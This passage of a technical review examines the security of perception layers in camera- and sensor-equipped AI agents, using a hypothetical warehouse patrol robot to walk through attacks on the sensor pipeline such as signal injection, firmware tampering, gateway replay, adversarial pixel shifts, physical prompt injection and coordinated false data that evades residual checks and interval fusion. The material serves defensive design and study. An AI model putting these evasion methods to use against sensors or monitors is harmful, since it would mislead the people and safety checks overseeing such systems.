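# Security of the Perception Layer in AI Agents That Use Cameras and Sensors

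## How sensor data becomes an agent's context

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by repeatedly observing, choosing an action and carrying it out. Some agents work entirely inside a computer. Others use cameras, microphones, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) to drive cars, move goods, control a house's locks and heating, or monitor a building. These agents perceive their surroundings only through a description that software computes from sensor readings. If that description is wrong, an agent can plan correctly and still brake for an obstacle that does not exist.

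The perception layer is the part of the agent that turns sensor data into a description the agent can reason about. Readings travel from the sensor to the model through a data pipeline, which includes firmware, cables, networks, cloud services and preprocessing. The description joins the agent's context, which is everything the agent treats as known when it makes a decision, including current observations, memory and instructions. An attacker may want to cause an integrity failure by making the description false, or a confidentiality failure by reading what the sensors record.

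### A patrol robot

A hypothetical robot patrols a warehouse at night with its own camera and lidar. It also receives data from a fixed camera and a fixed radar in the loading bay through one building gateway, a small computer that connects the building's devices to the robot's network. During its patrol, the robot decides whether to stop, open a door or call a guard. Security Sales & Integration's *ASSA ABLOY and Boston Dynamics Partner to Increase Spot Robot Security Patrols* (2024) describes a real system that lets Spot patrol robots unlock and open access-controlled doors on their own.

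The robot has four sensors but fewer than four independent routes for their data. The gateway is a shared path, meaning that data from several sensors pass through it. An attacker who takes over the gateway can alter the data from both the fixed camera and the fixed radar, and can make the two agree. The robot's own computer is also a shared path, used by all four sensors.

### One camera frame, from lens to memory

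An attacker can interfere with a robot's camera before it produces a frame. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) sorts physical attacks on cameras by where the disturbance sits: in the scene, in light shone into the camera, or on the camera's own optics. A doctored poster in the scene affects every robot that passes it. Shining light into the camera requires a person or device to be present during the attack. A sticker or scratch on the lens affects only that robot and requires a few moments alone with it, but the attacker can be far away when it takes effect.

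Light that passes through the lens falls on a grid of photodiodes. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how each photodiode builds up a charge in proportion to the light that reaches it through a filter that passes only red, green or blue. Many sensors expose and read out the grid row by row. Converters turn the charges into numbers, and the chip sends a stream of raw values, one colour per pixel, along a cable or circuit-board trace.

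An attacker can change those values without touching the cable, because metal conductors act as unintended antennas. Zhang and colleagues transmitted radio waves that induced voltages in the cable between an image sensor and a small computer. Noisy dots appeared in the picture, and the later colour reconstruction produced coloured strips where whole rows of data were missing. Their antenna stood 5 to 20 centimetres from the target. It would be difficult to keep an antenna that close to a moving robot, but easier if the robot were standing at a charging dock.

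Image-processing software, often part of the camera's firmware (the built-in software that runs a device), turns the sensor's raw values into a picture. It corrects for the sensor's output in darkness, fills in dead pixels from their neighbours and interpolates the two missing colours at each pixel. It then reduces noise, adjusts white balance, compresses the range of brightness and sharpens edges. In the conventional pipeline that *FreqAdapt* (2026) describes, the final steps reduce the picture to 8-bit depth and compress it with some loss.

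These settings strongly affect a robot's performance. *RawVLA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) held the simulated scene, task and robot state fixed and varied only the image processing. Exposure had the largest effect: robot-control models worked within a limited range around the default, but their performance collapsed when the image was severely under- or overexposed. In a separate test in extreme low light, the same control model, PI-0.5, completed 3.6% of its tasks with standard processing and 38.7% with a learned replacement. The study did not involve an attack, but its results suggest that an attacker could seriously impair a robot by changing a few firmware parameters, without adding a false object to the image. The attacker would need access to the device's storage or its update channel. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that malicious firmware can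 survive a reboot if the device does not authenticate its software at start-up and on update.

The order of these stages varies between products. In a network camera like the one in the loading bay, the sensor, processing and compression usually share one housing, and the long cable carries video that is already processed and compressed.

On the robot, frames travel as messages through middleware, software that carries messages between a machine's components. One widely used example, the Robot Operating System (ROS), had no authentication in its first version and sent messages in plain text, so an intruder on the network could read them or inject new ones (*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, 2026). ROS 2 has a security extension, SROS 2, that provides authentication, access control and encryption. Even with SROS 2, the discovery phase, in which components find one another, reveals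 enough for an eavesdropper to map the robot's software. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) observes that the guarantees of SROS 2 start when a message enters the protected system. SROS 2 will therefore deliver a false frame intact if the camera's driver hands one over.

The fixed camera's video takes a longer route, over the building network, through the gateway and, in many installations, through a cloud service for storage or analysis. Anyone who operates one of these systems, or breaks into one, may be able to view the video and perhaps replace it. *Agentic Edge AI*, an overview by Huq and Reyes from the security company Trend Micro, lists breaches of cloud servers that collect video from many devices, along with hijacked update channels that push altered models to thousands of machines at once.

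Software then crops the frame, resizes it and rescales its pixel values to suit the model. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) inserts one attack at this point. The attack uses a single calculation to shift each pixel value by at most a small fixed amount, in the direction that most increases the model's error. It barely changes the frame rate. But it assumes a lot, because the attacker must already have code running on the vehicle's computer and have either the model's internal parameters or a good substitute for them.

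Next comes sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, describe two main strategies. Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed data, for instance by projecting lidar points onto the camera image, before any software looks for objects. In late fusion each sensor has its own detector, and a further program matches the results. It treats a lidar detection and a camera detection as the same object when

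IoU(Proj(b_L), b_C) > τ

where b_L is the three-dimensional box from the lidar, Proj projects it onto the image, b_C is the camera's box, and τ is a threshold that the designer sets. IoU, or intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

The designer must also decide how the patrol robot should treat an object that only one sensor detects. If the robot ignores such objects, an attacker can hide a person by defeating the camera alone. If it stops for every detection, a phantom object in the lidar data is enough to halt it. Khan and colleagues call fusion logic a new dependency for this kind of reason. Fusion protects the robot only while enough of its inputs remain trustworthy. It also depends on clocks. Feng and colleagues note that interference with a device's clock can put camera and lidar data out of step, so the model works from stale or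 inconsistent observations.

Some agents pass the picture to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, such as a description or a plan. The model's image encoder converts the picture into numbers that the model processes together with its text instructions. Either way, the result enters the context, and the agent may store part of it in memory. Someone who can write to that memory can plant a false observation there without going near a camera.

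*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies attackers by their knowledge and access as well as by their position in the pipeline. A black-box attacker can talk to the robot, move objects around it and watch what it does. A gray-box attacker knows something of its design, and a white-box attacker has the model's parameters or training data. A system-level attacker can reach message channels, credentials or cloud interfaces. An intruder with a poster is a black-box attacker, while a dishonest maintenance contractor might have system-level access without knowing anything about the model.

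### Separate modules or a single model

Khan and colleagues describe the standard autonomous-vehicle design as having three modules. Perception produces a list of objects, each with a box, a label and a confidence score. Planning works out a route from that list, and control issues the steering and braking commands. Each module treats the previous one's output as correct, so an early error affects every later step. However, an engineer can log the object list, and a second program can check it. If the patrol robot's camera module lists a person four metres away and its lidar module lists nothing, that program can detect the disagreement.

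A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements. It may produce no object list, map or written plan. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out that the model's internal activations are then among the few things anyone can inspect before it outputs an action, and those activations may have no readable meaning. A VLM that plans in words falls somewhere between the two designs. A person or program can read its plan, but the VLM can also mistake words in the scene for instructions, which is the weakness that physical prompt injection exploits.

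Modular agents are not necessarily safer than VLAs. Designers can add checks at the interfaces between modules, but the interfaces give no protection if the planner accepts whatever arrives. Attackers can also target these interfaces, for example by forging an object list, which is impossible in a system that has no such list. It is clearer that modular agents make failures easier to diagnose. After a modular robot opens the wrong door, an investigator can ask which module went wrong first, but with a VLA that question may have no clear answer.

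### How one false reading spreads

Liu, Guo and colleagues write one round of an agent's work as

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

The agent takes as input the user's task u, the memory and history m, and the raw observation o. From these it forms a world state s, such as a map or a list of objects, then produces internal reasoning h, a plan p and an executable action a. The action changes the robot's own condition r and the physical surroundings x. The loop then repeats at t + 1 with a new observation, oₜ₊₁, of the changed surroundings.

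In the warehouse, an attacker who controls the gateway replaces the live video from the loading bay with a recording of the bay when it was empty. Substituting genuine recorded data for live data is called a replay attack. The attacker also sends matching radar data. At 02:10 the robot's world state therefore shows the bay as empty, so the robot plans to skip it and turns down the office corridor. Its own camera and lidar, which the attacker has never tampered with, now point away from the bay, so their next readings are accurate but contain nothing about the intruder. The robot also stores a note that the bay was clear at 02:10, and when it later decides whether to open the bay door, the note counts in favour of opening it.

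Something similar happens within seconds in a VLA. These models often issue a short sequence of movements at once. A disturbed image changes the start of the sequence, the movement changes the camera's viewpoint, and the new view affects the next decision. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore consider the size of a pixel change a poor guide to the harm it does. They also expect false memories to outlast the attack that created them, since the agent may retrieve them repeatedly and include them in its own summaries. Google's guide to agent risks, *Focus on Agents*, contains the same warning. The reasoning is plausible, but researchers have so far rarely tested memory attacks on robots.

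Many errors are temporary. A robot that pauses for a phantom obstacle can move on when the phantom disappears from the next frame. But an error can have lasting effects if the agent does something it cannot undo before the error clears. Feng and colleagues describe a case in which a laser pulse creates a ghost object in the perception output and the planner orders an emergency brake. The vehicle brakes even if the ghost lasts only a fraction of a second.

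### Three ways to arrive at a false picture

The robot's description might include a uniformed guard beside the door when no guard is there. Someone may have stood a life-sized cardboard figure in the aisle, which the camera recorded accurately. Or the aisle may have been empty, but an attacker interfered with the light or the signal in the cable, causing a false reading. The remaining possibility is that the camera recorded the empty aisle correctly and someone altered the reading later, in the middleware, at a gateway or in the robot's stored world state.

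Liu, Guo and colleagues use a similar idea to classify attacks by the first trust boundary that the attacker breaks, regardless of what the robot ends up doing. Malicious text that a camera reads correctly goes in one category, distorted sensor signals in another and forged world states in a third. They group printed adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to confuse a model, with distorted signals. This choice is debatable because a camera records a printed patch just as faithfully as a printed sign. The mistake happens afterwards, in the model, so replacing the camera would not help.

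Which protections can work depends on whether an attacker changes the sensor data or the scene in front of the sensor. If a robot's camera cryptographically signs each frame, the robot can detect later changes to that frame. Signing doesn't protect the robot from a cardboard cutout of a guard, because the camera will sign an accurate image of the cutout.

### Integrity and four related properties

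*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) assesses attacks on vehicle cameras and other sensors in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three traditional properties of computer security. Sensor data also need freshness and provenance, because a genuine reading can be out of date and an accurate one can come from an unknown source.

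| Property | Meaning | How the patrol robot could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody without the right to do so has altered or forged the data | Altered firmware doubles the lidar's distances, so a wall two metres away appears at four |
| Confidentiality | Only authorised parties can learn what the data reveal | An eavesdropper reconstructs the fixed camera's view from its electromagnetic emissions |
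| Availability | Data arrive when the agent needs them | Radio noise jams the fixed radar |
| Freshness | The reading describes the present, and nobody has delayed or replayed it | The gateway delivers last night's video of an empty bay |
| Provenance | A record shows which device produced the data and what has happened to them since | A frame arrives with nothing to show whether it came from the bay camera or from a laptop on the same network |

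A mechanism that protects one security property can leave another unprotected. A replayed video passes a check for altered bits because none of its bits have changed, so the robot also needs proof of when the video was recorded. Encryption hides the contents of a video stream but not necessarily its data volume, which may rise when something moves in front of the camera. An unintended signal like this is called a side channel. Integrity can also hold for the data but fail for the robot's interpretation of it. The photograph of the cardboard guard is unaltered, but the robot still misidentifies the cardboard as a real guard.

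### How Google, AWS and Trend Micro draw the layer

"Perception layer" has no settled boundary, and three companies that publish security guidance each draw it differently. In Google's diagram, an agent's application collects the user's instructions along with implicit context, which includes sensor readings, application data and recently opened documents. The perception component processes this mixture before it reaches the reasoning core. Its main security task is to distinguish the user's commands from untrusted data.

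AWS, Amazon's cloud business, divides an agent into perceiving, reasoning and acting. The perception layer takes in prompts, documents, sensor data, responses from other software and messages from other agents. AWS advises that conventional security frameworks can largely cover this layer. That advice is reasonable for responses from other software, whose sender can be authenticated, but much less convincing for cameras, because anyone who walks into view can change what a camera records.

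Trend Micro's definition of the perception layer is the narrowest. Huq and Reyes include only the sensors with their firmware and drivers, and they put interpretation in a separate "edge cognition" layer on the device. Blinding a camera with a laser is therefore an attack on perception, while using a sticker to make a model misread a stop sign is an attack on cognition. Sensor security needs a definition that also includes turning readings into a description, so it must cover Trend Micro's perception layer and part of its edge cognition layer.

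Google and Amazon sell cloud services for building agents, and Trend Micro sells security software. The AWS page recommends Amazon's own Bedrock guardrails. The three companies' diagrams are useful for assigning responsibility, but they contain no measurements of how often attacks succeed.

Academic usage of "perception layer" also varies. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) places prompt injection and jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) in the perception layer, and finds that the research it reviews offers little on robots and other embodied agents. Figures for "perception-layer vulnerabilities" in that literature therefore mostly concern text rather than cameras.

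## What theory proves about corrupted sensors

Most of the mathematics on forged sensor data comes from control theory, where a power grid or a moving vehicle represents the world as a short list of numbers. This is much simpler than a robot interpreting a camera image, so researchers can prove exactly how many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate. Their proofs also explain why the patrol robot's shared gateway is so dangerous.

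### Recovering the true state

The state of a system is the set of numbers that, together with future commands, determines what it does next. For a robot in a straight corridor, position and speed are enough. The standard model of such a system under attack is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + a(t)

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the command and y(t) lists the readings of p sensors. The matrices A and B describe how the system moves, and C describes what each sensor measures. The attack a(t) is zero for every uncorrupted sensor and can take any value for a corrupted one. The attacker controls a fixed set of at most s sensors, and the defender knows s but not which sensors are in the set. The model has no noise, so uncorrupted sensors give exact readings.

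A system is observable if its readings over a few steps determine its state. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system r-sparse observable if it stays observable after any r sensors are removed. They prove that the defender can recover the state exactly, however the attacker corrupts up to s sensors, if and only if the system is 2s-sparse observable.

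The system must be 2s-sparse observable, rather than s-sparse observable, because the defender has to rule out every other state that could explain the readings. Suppose two different states, x and x′, both fit the readings, each with its own set of at most s corrupted sensors. Together the two sets contain at most 2s sensors. The remaining sensors are uncorrupted under both explanations, so they would give the same readings whether the state were x or x′. They therefore cannot distinguish the two states, which means the system is not 2s-sparse observable.

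Conversely, if a system stops being observable when it loses some group of 2s sensors, then two different states produce identical readings on all the other sensors. When the system is in one of these states, an attacker can take over half of the group and make those s sensors report what they would in the other state. The remaining half still report the true state, and the defender cannot tell which half is corrupted.

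How many corrupted sensors a defender can tolerate depends on what the sensors measure as well as how many there are. Suppose three sensors measure the corridor robot's position and two measure only its speed. The defender can compute speed from two successive position readings, but can't compute position from speed readings alone. At least one position sensor remains after the loss of any two sensors, so the defender can tolerate one corrupted sensor. The defender can't tolerate two, even though that is fewer than half of the five. An attacker who controls two position sensors can shift both readings by the same distance so that they outnumber the one correct position reading, and the speed readings fit either position.

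In *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) reach the same condition through error-correcting codes, which add redundant symbols to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. They treat each sensor's readings over time as one symbol. If θ is the largest number of sensors that a system can lose, in any combination, and stay observable, the readings for two different states differ in at least θ + 1 sensors. The defender can then detect an attack on up to θ sensors, but can correct one only if it affects fewer than (θ + 1)/2. If all four of the patrol robot's sensors measure the same distance, θ is 3, so the robot can detect a forgery in up to three sensors but correct a forgery in only one. When it detects a forgery that it cannot correct, it may still be able to stop and call a guard.

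Noise makes corrupted sensors harder to identify, because it can also cause small disagreements between sensors. Mishra and colleagues run a Kalman filter, a standard estimator that combines predictions with noisy readings, on every subset of sensors that could be the uncorrupted one, and look for a subset whose readings are consistent with its own estimate. In a simulation with two of five sensors under attack, only one of the ten filters passed this test, the one using the three uncorrupted sensors. They also prove that no estimator can guarantee a smaller error than the uncorrupted sensors would give alone, for the worst choice of which sensors those are, because an attacker can always blank the corrupted ones.

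The number of subsets to check grows quickly with the number of sensors. With fifteen sensors, five of them corrupted, there are 3,003 subsets, and at that size Mishra and colleagues' logic-based search was about ten times faster than trying them all. For a robot with four sensors, trying every subset takes negligible computation.

### Why half is the limit

When every sensor measures the same quantity, sparse observability depends only on the number of sensors. Yang and Lv (2021) prove in *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that a vehicle can recover the distance to the vehicle ahead if and only if fewer than half of its sensors are under attack.

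The proof of the limit compares two worlds. Suppose the patrol robot's four sensors measure the distance to a crate. In one world the crate is 10 metres away, and the attacker makes the fixed camera and fixed radar report 7. In the other world the crate is 7 metres away, and the attacker makes the robot's own camera and lidar report 10. The robot receives the same four numbers in both worlds: 10, 10, 7 and 7. Any answer it gives is therefore wrong in at least one of them. More computing power doesn't help, because the input doesn't distinguish the two worlds. The robot can determine the distance only if it knows something more, for example that nobody can tamper with its own lidar.

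Yang and Lv give a method that works with noisy sensors when fewer than half are corrupt. If q of the N sensors may be corrupt, the method averages each group of N − q sensors and finds the reading in the group that lies furthest from that average. It keeps the group in which this largest gap is smallest. The error of that group's average is at most three times the largest noise of any sensor, however extreme the forged values. This is because at least one group contains only honest sensors, and no reading in it can lie more than two noise bounds from its average. The largest gap in the kept group is no bigger, and the group contains at least one honest sensor, whose reading is within one noise bound of the truth. The attacker can even switch to different sensors from one moment to the next, provided that fewer than half are corrupt at any time. Shoukry and Tabuada's theorem does not allow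 for such switching.

### A claim of recovery beyond half

Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, reports that a system's state can be recovered exactly even when half or more of the sensors are corrupted, and calls the earlier conditions "more conservative". The method computes a candidate state for every possible group of sensors of a fixed size by discarding that group and using the rest. Some of the discarded groups contain all the corrupted sensors, so the true state must be among the candidates. If s of the p sensors are corrupted, the system is (s+1)-sparse observable, and each group has s + 1 members, the true state appears at least p − s times, and the defender can look for a value that repeats.

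In Liu's example, the attacker corrupts four of six sensors. Discarding five sensors at a time leaves six candidate states, each computed from a single sensor. Two candidates agree exactly and match the true state. The other four are wrong and far apart because the attack signals, a mixture of large offsets and sine waves, are unrelated.

A coordinated attacker would do better. Suppose the attacker picks a displacement d of the starting state and adds to each corrupted sensor i the signal that d alone would produce, Cᵢ Aᵗ d, where Cᵢ is that sensor's row of C. All four corrupted sensors then yield the same false state, x + d, which appears on the list four times, while the true state appears twice. The attacker has to know A and C but not the true state. Liu derives the conditions under which an attacker defeats the method and judges them very hard to meet. That is right for a random fault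 or a careless intruder, but the attacker in the older theorems knows the system and can write any value to the corrupted sensors, so they can meet the conditions by calculating Cᵢ Aᵗ d for each one.

The half-of-sensors limit still holds, because the 2s condition is a guarantee against every possible attack, while Liu's method works against generic attacks, in which the false values do not happen to line up. The worst case matters more for security, especially where a shared path such as the warehouse gateway lets one attacker control several sensors.

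In *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) call a state plausible if it fits the readings with at most s sensors corrupted. A 2s-sparse observable system leaves one plausible state, and a system that is only s-sparse observable leaves a finite number. Without s-sparse observability, some attacks leave infinitely many. For example, if up to two of four distance sensors may be corrupted, the readings 10, 10, 7 and 7 leave two plausible distances, 10 and 7.

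A short list of plausible states can be enough to act on. Tan and colleagues propose a controller that accepts only commands that are safe for every state on the list. The patrol robot would treat the crate as 7 metres away, which avoids a collision but wastes time if the crate is really 10 metres away. A command that is safe for every state does not always exist. To guarantee safety in advance against all attacks, Tan and colleagues require more than 2s sensors, and any states an attacker can confuse must match in everything the safety limit depends on. Listing the plausible states is also a computational burden. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) notes that one approach has to go through all possible sets of attacked sensors.

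### Fusing intervals

An older approach, from Marzullo's *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (1990), needs no equations of motion. It replaces each reading with an interval that is certain to contain the true value if the sensor is working. The more precise the sensor, the narrower the interval. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, at least n − f intervals contain the true value, so a point in fewer than n − f intervals cannot be the true value. The algorithm finds the lowest and highest points that lie in at least n − f intervals and returns everything between them.

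Suppose the crate is 10 metres from the patrol robot, and software converts all four sensors' readings into distances from the robot. The robot's camera gives [9, 12], its lidar gives [9.5, 10.5], and the fixed radar gives [9.8, 11.2]. An attacker has taken over only the fixed camera, which reports [11, 14]. With n = 4 and f = 1, a point must lie in at least three of the intervals.

| Distance in metres | Intervals that cover it | Number |
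|---|---|---|
| 9 to 9.5 | Robot's camera | 1 |
| 9.5 to 9.8 | Robot's camera, lidar | 2 |
| 9.8 to 10.5 | Robot's camera, lidar, radar | 3 |
| 10.5 to 11 | Robot's camera, radar | 2 |
| 11 to 11.2 | Robot's camera, radar, fixed camera | 3 |
| 11.2 to 12 | Robot's camera, fixed camera | 2 |
| 12 to 14 | Fixed camera | 1 |

Two stretches qualify, and the algorithm returns the whole span from 9.8 to 11.2, including the gap between them, which cannot contain the true distance. Marzullo fills such gaps so that the control program always receives a single interval. The forged reading only widens this interval, which still contains the true distance.

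An attacker who controls only the fixed camera cannot stretch the fused interval much further. Ivanov, Pajic and Lee point out in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* that an attacker who hears the other sensors' messages before sending can place a false interval where it does the most damage. In the warehouse, the attacker would send [9.5, 11.2], and the fused result would be exactly that interval. They therefore recommend that the most precise sensors transmit first, which the fusion designer can arrange without new hardware. They tested their approach on an unmanned ground robot.

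If the attacker instead takes over the gateway, they can make the radar and the fixed camera both report [11.5, 12.5]. The robot's own camera still gives [9, 12] and its lidar [9.5, 10.5]. Only the points from 11.5 to 12 are in three intervals, so the algorithm returns [11.5, 12], which excludes the true distance of 10 metres. This false interval is 0.5 metres wide, while the correct one was 1.4 metres wide, so a robot that treats narrower intervals as more reliable will trust the false one more.

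Marzullo's method for finding faulty sensors then makes the problem worse, because it flags any sensor whose interval misses the fused result. Here, the robot would report its lidar, the most precise of the uncorrupted sensors, as broken and would flag neither of the two sensors with forged readings.

*Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval* (Rushby, 2002) gives a computer-checked proof that the interval always contains the correct value if at most f sensors are wrong. Here the algorithm has run correctly, but the proof doesn't apply because the gateway has made two sensors wrong and the designer allowed for only one. Rushby's own reservation is that the algorithm can be unstable. In the example with one forged sensor, moving the lower end of the fixed camera's interval from 11.2 to 11.21 metres makes the upper end of the result drop from 11.2 to 10.5 metres. He prefers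 a variant by Schmid and Schossmaier in which small changes in the readings produce only small changes in the output.

The designer could allow for two wrong sensors by setting f = 2. A point then needs to lie in only two intervals to count, and the result under the gateway attack is [9.5, 12.5], which contains the truth. But the guarantee is now very weak. Ivanov and colleagues summarise Marzullo's bounds on the width of the result. If f is below a third of n, the result is never wider than some honest sensor's interval. If f is at least a third but below half, the result is never wider than some sensor's interval, but that sensor may be corrupted. If f is half of n or more, as here, the result can be as wide as the attacker likes. By reporting [100, 101] from both forged sensors, the attacker would stretch the robot's result to [9.5, 101] metres.

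### False data that leave no trace

Many systems combine their readings by least squares, which finds the state that best fits all the readings at once, and they raise an alarm if the fit is poor. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can defeat that alarm completely. Their model is

z = Hx + e

where z lists the meter readings, x is the state of the grid, e is measurement error, and the matrix H describes how each reading depends on the state. The least-squares estimate is

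x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W gives more weight to more precise meters. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the part of the readings that the estimate fails to explain. The control centre suspects bad data if the size of the residual exceeds a threshold.

Let the attacker choose any false shift c and add a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWH is the identity matrix. The new residual is

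(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. The estimate has moved by exactly c, by as much as the attacker likes, and the alarm is no more likely to sound than before. A stricter threshold makes no difference.

In the patrol robot example, an attacker may need to corrupt only two sensors to go unnoticed. Suppose the robot estimates its distance to a crate, which only its own camera and lidar can see, and an intruder's distance from the bay door, which only the fixed camera and fixed radar can measure. The fixed camera reads 6.1 metres and the radar 5.9, so with equal weights the estimate is 6.0 and each reading differs from it by 0.1. If the attacker adds 3 metres to the camera's reading alone, the estimate becomes 7.5 and each reading is 1.6 off, which is easy to notice. If the attacker adds 3 metres to both readings, the estimate becomes 9.0 and each is again only 0.1 off.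 The robot's own camera and lidar can't reveal the attack because their readings don't depend on the intruder's distance from the door.

Power grids have the same weakness on a larger scale because each meter depends on only a few parts of the state. In the longer version of their paper, published in 2011, Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated a standard test grid with 1,122 meters. To shift one chosen state variable by a specific amount, the attacker usually had to compromise only ten meters. Liu, Ning and Reiter also prove that with m meters and d state variables, control of any m − d + 1 meters is always enough for some undetectable attack. The patrol robot has four readings and two distances, so control of any three sensors is enough. Some pairs are also enough, and the gateway controls one of them.

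The condition is again sparse observability. An undetectable attack through a given set of sensors exists exactly when the remaining sensors cannot determine the state, because the attacker can then move the state in a direction that the remaining sensors do not register.

Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledge several practical difficulties. The attacker has to know H, which changes whenever a line goes out of service and which the power company keeps in a guarded control centre. Many meters stand behind fences. The linear model is an approximation that becomes less accurate on large grids, and an experienced operator might notice something odd. Some of these obstacles are smaller when the target is a robot. Its sensors usually stay in the same places and measure the same things, anyone with access to the same model of robot can study it, and a patrol robot at night may have no operator watching.

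### Replayed data and a random signal

An attacker who does not know H can still mount a replay attack, such as playing back the old video of the empty bay. A system in steady operation produces similar readings from hour to hour, so old readings pass the same residual test as new ones. Mishra and colleagues cite Mo and Sinopoli's *Secure Control against Replay Attacks* (2009) on detecting such attacks.

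To detect replayed sensor readings, a defender can have the controller add a small random signal, called a physical watermark, to its commands. Replayed readings contain the response to an old signal, so the controller can check whether incoming readings respond to the current one.

Suppose the bay camera had a motor and the robot could tell it where to point. The robot normally commands an angle of zero, and it can read the actual angle from the video with a random error of variance σ². The residual is the angle in the video minus the commanded angle. In live video it has variance σ², and in a replay it also has variance σ², so the test cannot tell them apart. Now the robot adds a random offset Δ(t) with variance q to each command. Live video follows the offset, so its residual still has variance σ². Video recorded T steps earlier shows the old offset, so the residual becomes

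Δ(t − T) − Δ(t) + error

which has variance σ² + 2q. The larger q is, the more clearly a replay stands out. But the camera now points away from its target, with a mean squared error of q, all day and every day, whether or not anyone attacks.

The trade-off is steep because smaller offsets make a replay much harder to detect. Suppose the reading error and the offset are both normally distributed, the error has a standard deviation of half a degree, and the robot accepts a false alarm in 1% of its tests. If the offsets also have a standard deviation of half a degree, a test over ten readings catches a replay about 65% of the time. Reducing that to a quarter of a degree lowers the detection rate to about 12%. Waiting for fifty readings raises it to about 44%, but the delay may give an intruder time to get through the door.

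A watermark also has to stay secret and reach the sensor. If the robot's commands to the camera travel through the compromised gateway in readable form, the attacker can see each offset and shift the recorded picture to match. A fixed camera does not respond to commands, so the robot would need another way to mark the scene, such as a lamp in the bay that it switches on and off at random. Forged timestamps are a separate way to pass off old data as new, and experiments on data in transit test them directly.

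### Whether the assumptions hold for learned perception

The patrol robot's cameras produce images rather than distances, and a neural network trained on examples interprets them. Several of the theorems' assumptions are reasonable for a power meter but much less so for such a network.

Shoukry and Tabuada's theorem requires the defender to know the matrix A, which describes how the state changes from one step to the next. A robot's manufacturer can supply a good model of the robot's own motion, but nobody has one for an intruder, who may stop, crouch or run. Marzullo's intervals require only a limit on how fast the measured quantity can change. If an intruder moves at up to 2 metres per second and a reading is 0.2 seconds old, the robot can add 0.4 metres to each end of the interval. This works for people and vehicles, although it widens the intervals, so not knowing the dynamics is the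 least serious of the problems.

The assumption of bounded error is harder to defend. A lidar's maker can state the maximum error of a correct reading, but a network that estimates distance from an image comes with an average error on a test set, which is a poor guide to its worst error. The network may also miss a person entirely, leaving no interval to fuse. Under the theorems, a camera whose network misreads a printed patch counts as a corrupted sensor, even though its hardware and cable are intact. An attacker can therefore use a sheet of paper to bring the robot to the limit of corrupted sensors it can tolerate, and bad lighting can do the same without an attacker.

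The worst-case theorems hold for any set of s sensors, related or not, but the choice of s or f brings in an assumption of independence. A designer who sets f = 1 for four sensors assumes that whatever corrupts one will not corrupt the others. Marzullo asks for sensors that fail independently. Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar (2022) analyze a later family of interval algorithms in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* and go further, assuming that a faulty sensor's readings are unrelated to the true value and to the other sensors. This assumption fits a broken sensor much better than a coordinated attacker. Ivanov and colleagues do consider a deliberate attacker, but their design relies on trusted network hardware to stop a compromised sensor from sending messages in another's name, whereas the warehouse gateway normally sends messages in the names of two sensors.

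A designer can partly fix this by counting routes instead of sensors. If everything from the gateway counts as one source, the robot has three sources: its camera with [9, 12], its lidar with [9.5, 10.5], and the gateway with [11.5, 12.5]. With n = 3 and f = 1, a point must lie in at least two intervals, and the fused result is [9.5, 12]. This interval is 2.5 metres wide, but it contains the true distance, which the four-sensor calculation excluded. Two cameras that feed the same network also count as one source, since one patch may fool both. Counting routes does not protect the robot's own computer, which all the data pass through.

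The last assumption is that the state is a list of numbers. Intervals, residuals and least squares all depend on subtracting one reading from another. A vision-language model may produce the sentence "a guard is standing by the door", and there is no obvious way to subtract that from a radar reading. A designer can extract numbers from the description, such as the guard's position, and test those against the other sensors. But a vision-language-action model may not provide a description.

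The impossibility result still holds here, because the two-worlds argument does not depend on 10 and 7 being numbers. If two sources report a guard and two report an empty aisle, and the attacker may control any two of them, no model can identify the uncorrupted pair, however well it is trained. Mishra and colleagues extend their limits on correction and detection to all noise-free systems, including nonlinear ones. The guarantees, however, require known error bounds and comparable outputs, which learned perception often lacks. Tests of real defences are needed to show how well cross-sensor checks work without them.

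## Experiments on the sensors, from the bench to commercial vehicles

The theorems take the number of corrupted sensors as given. Experiments show how hard it is to corrupt one, and how much control an attacker then has over the false readings. The longest series of experiments is on lidar, partly because an attacker can reach it with a laser from a distance.

### Why a lidar accepts a false echo

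A lidar fires a short laser pulse, waits for the light to bounce back and computes the distance as

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between firing and return. The division by two is there because the light travels out and back. Each measurement gives one point, and thousands of points form a point cloud.

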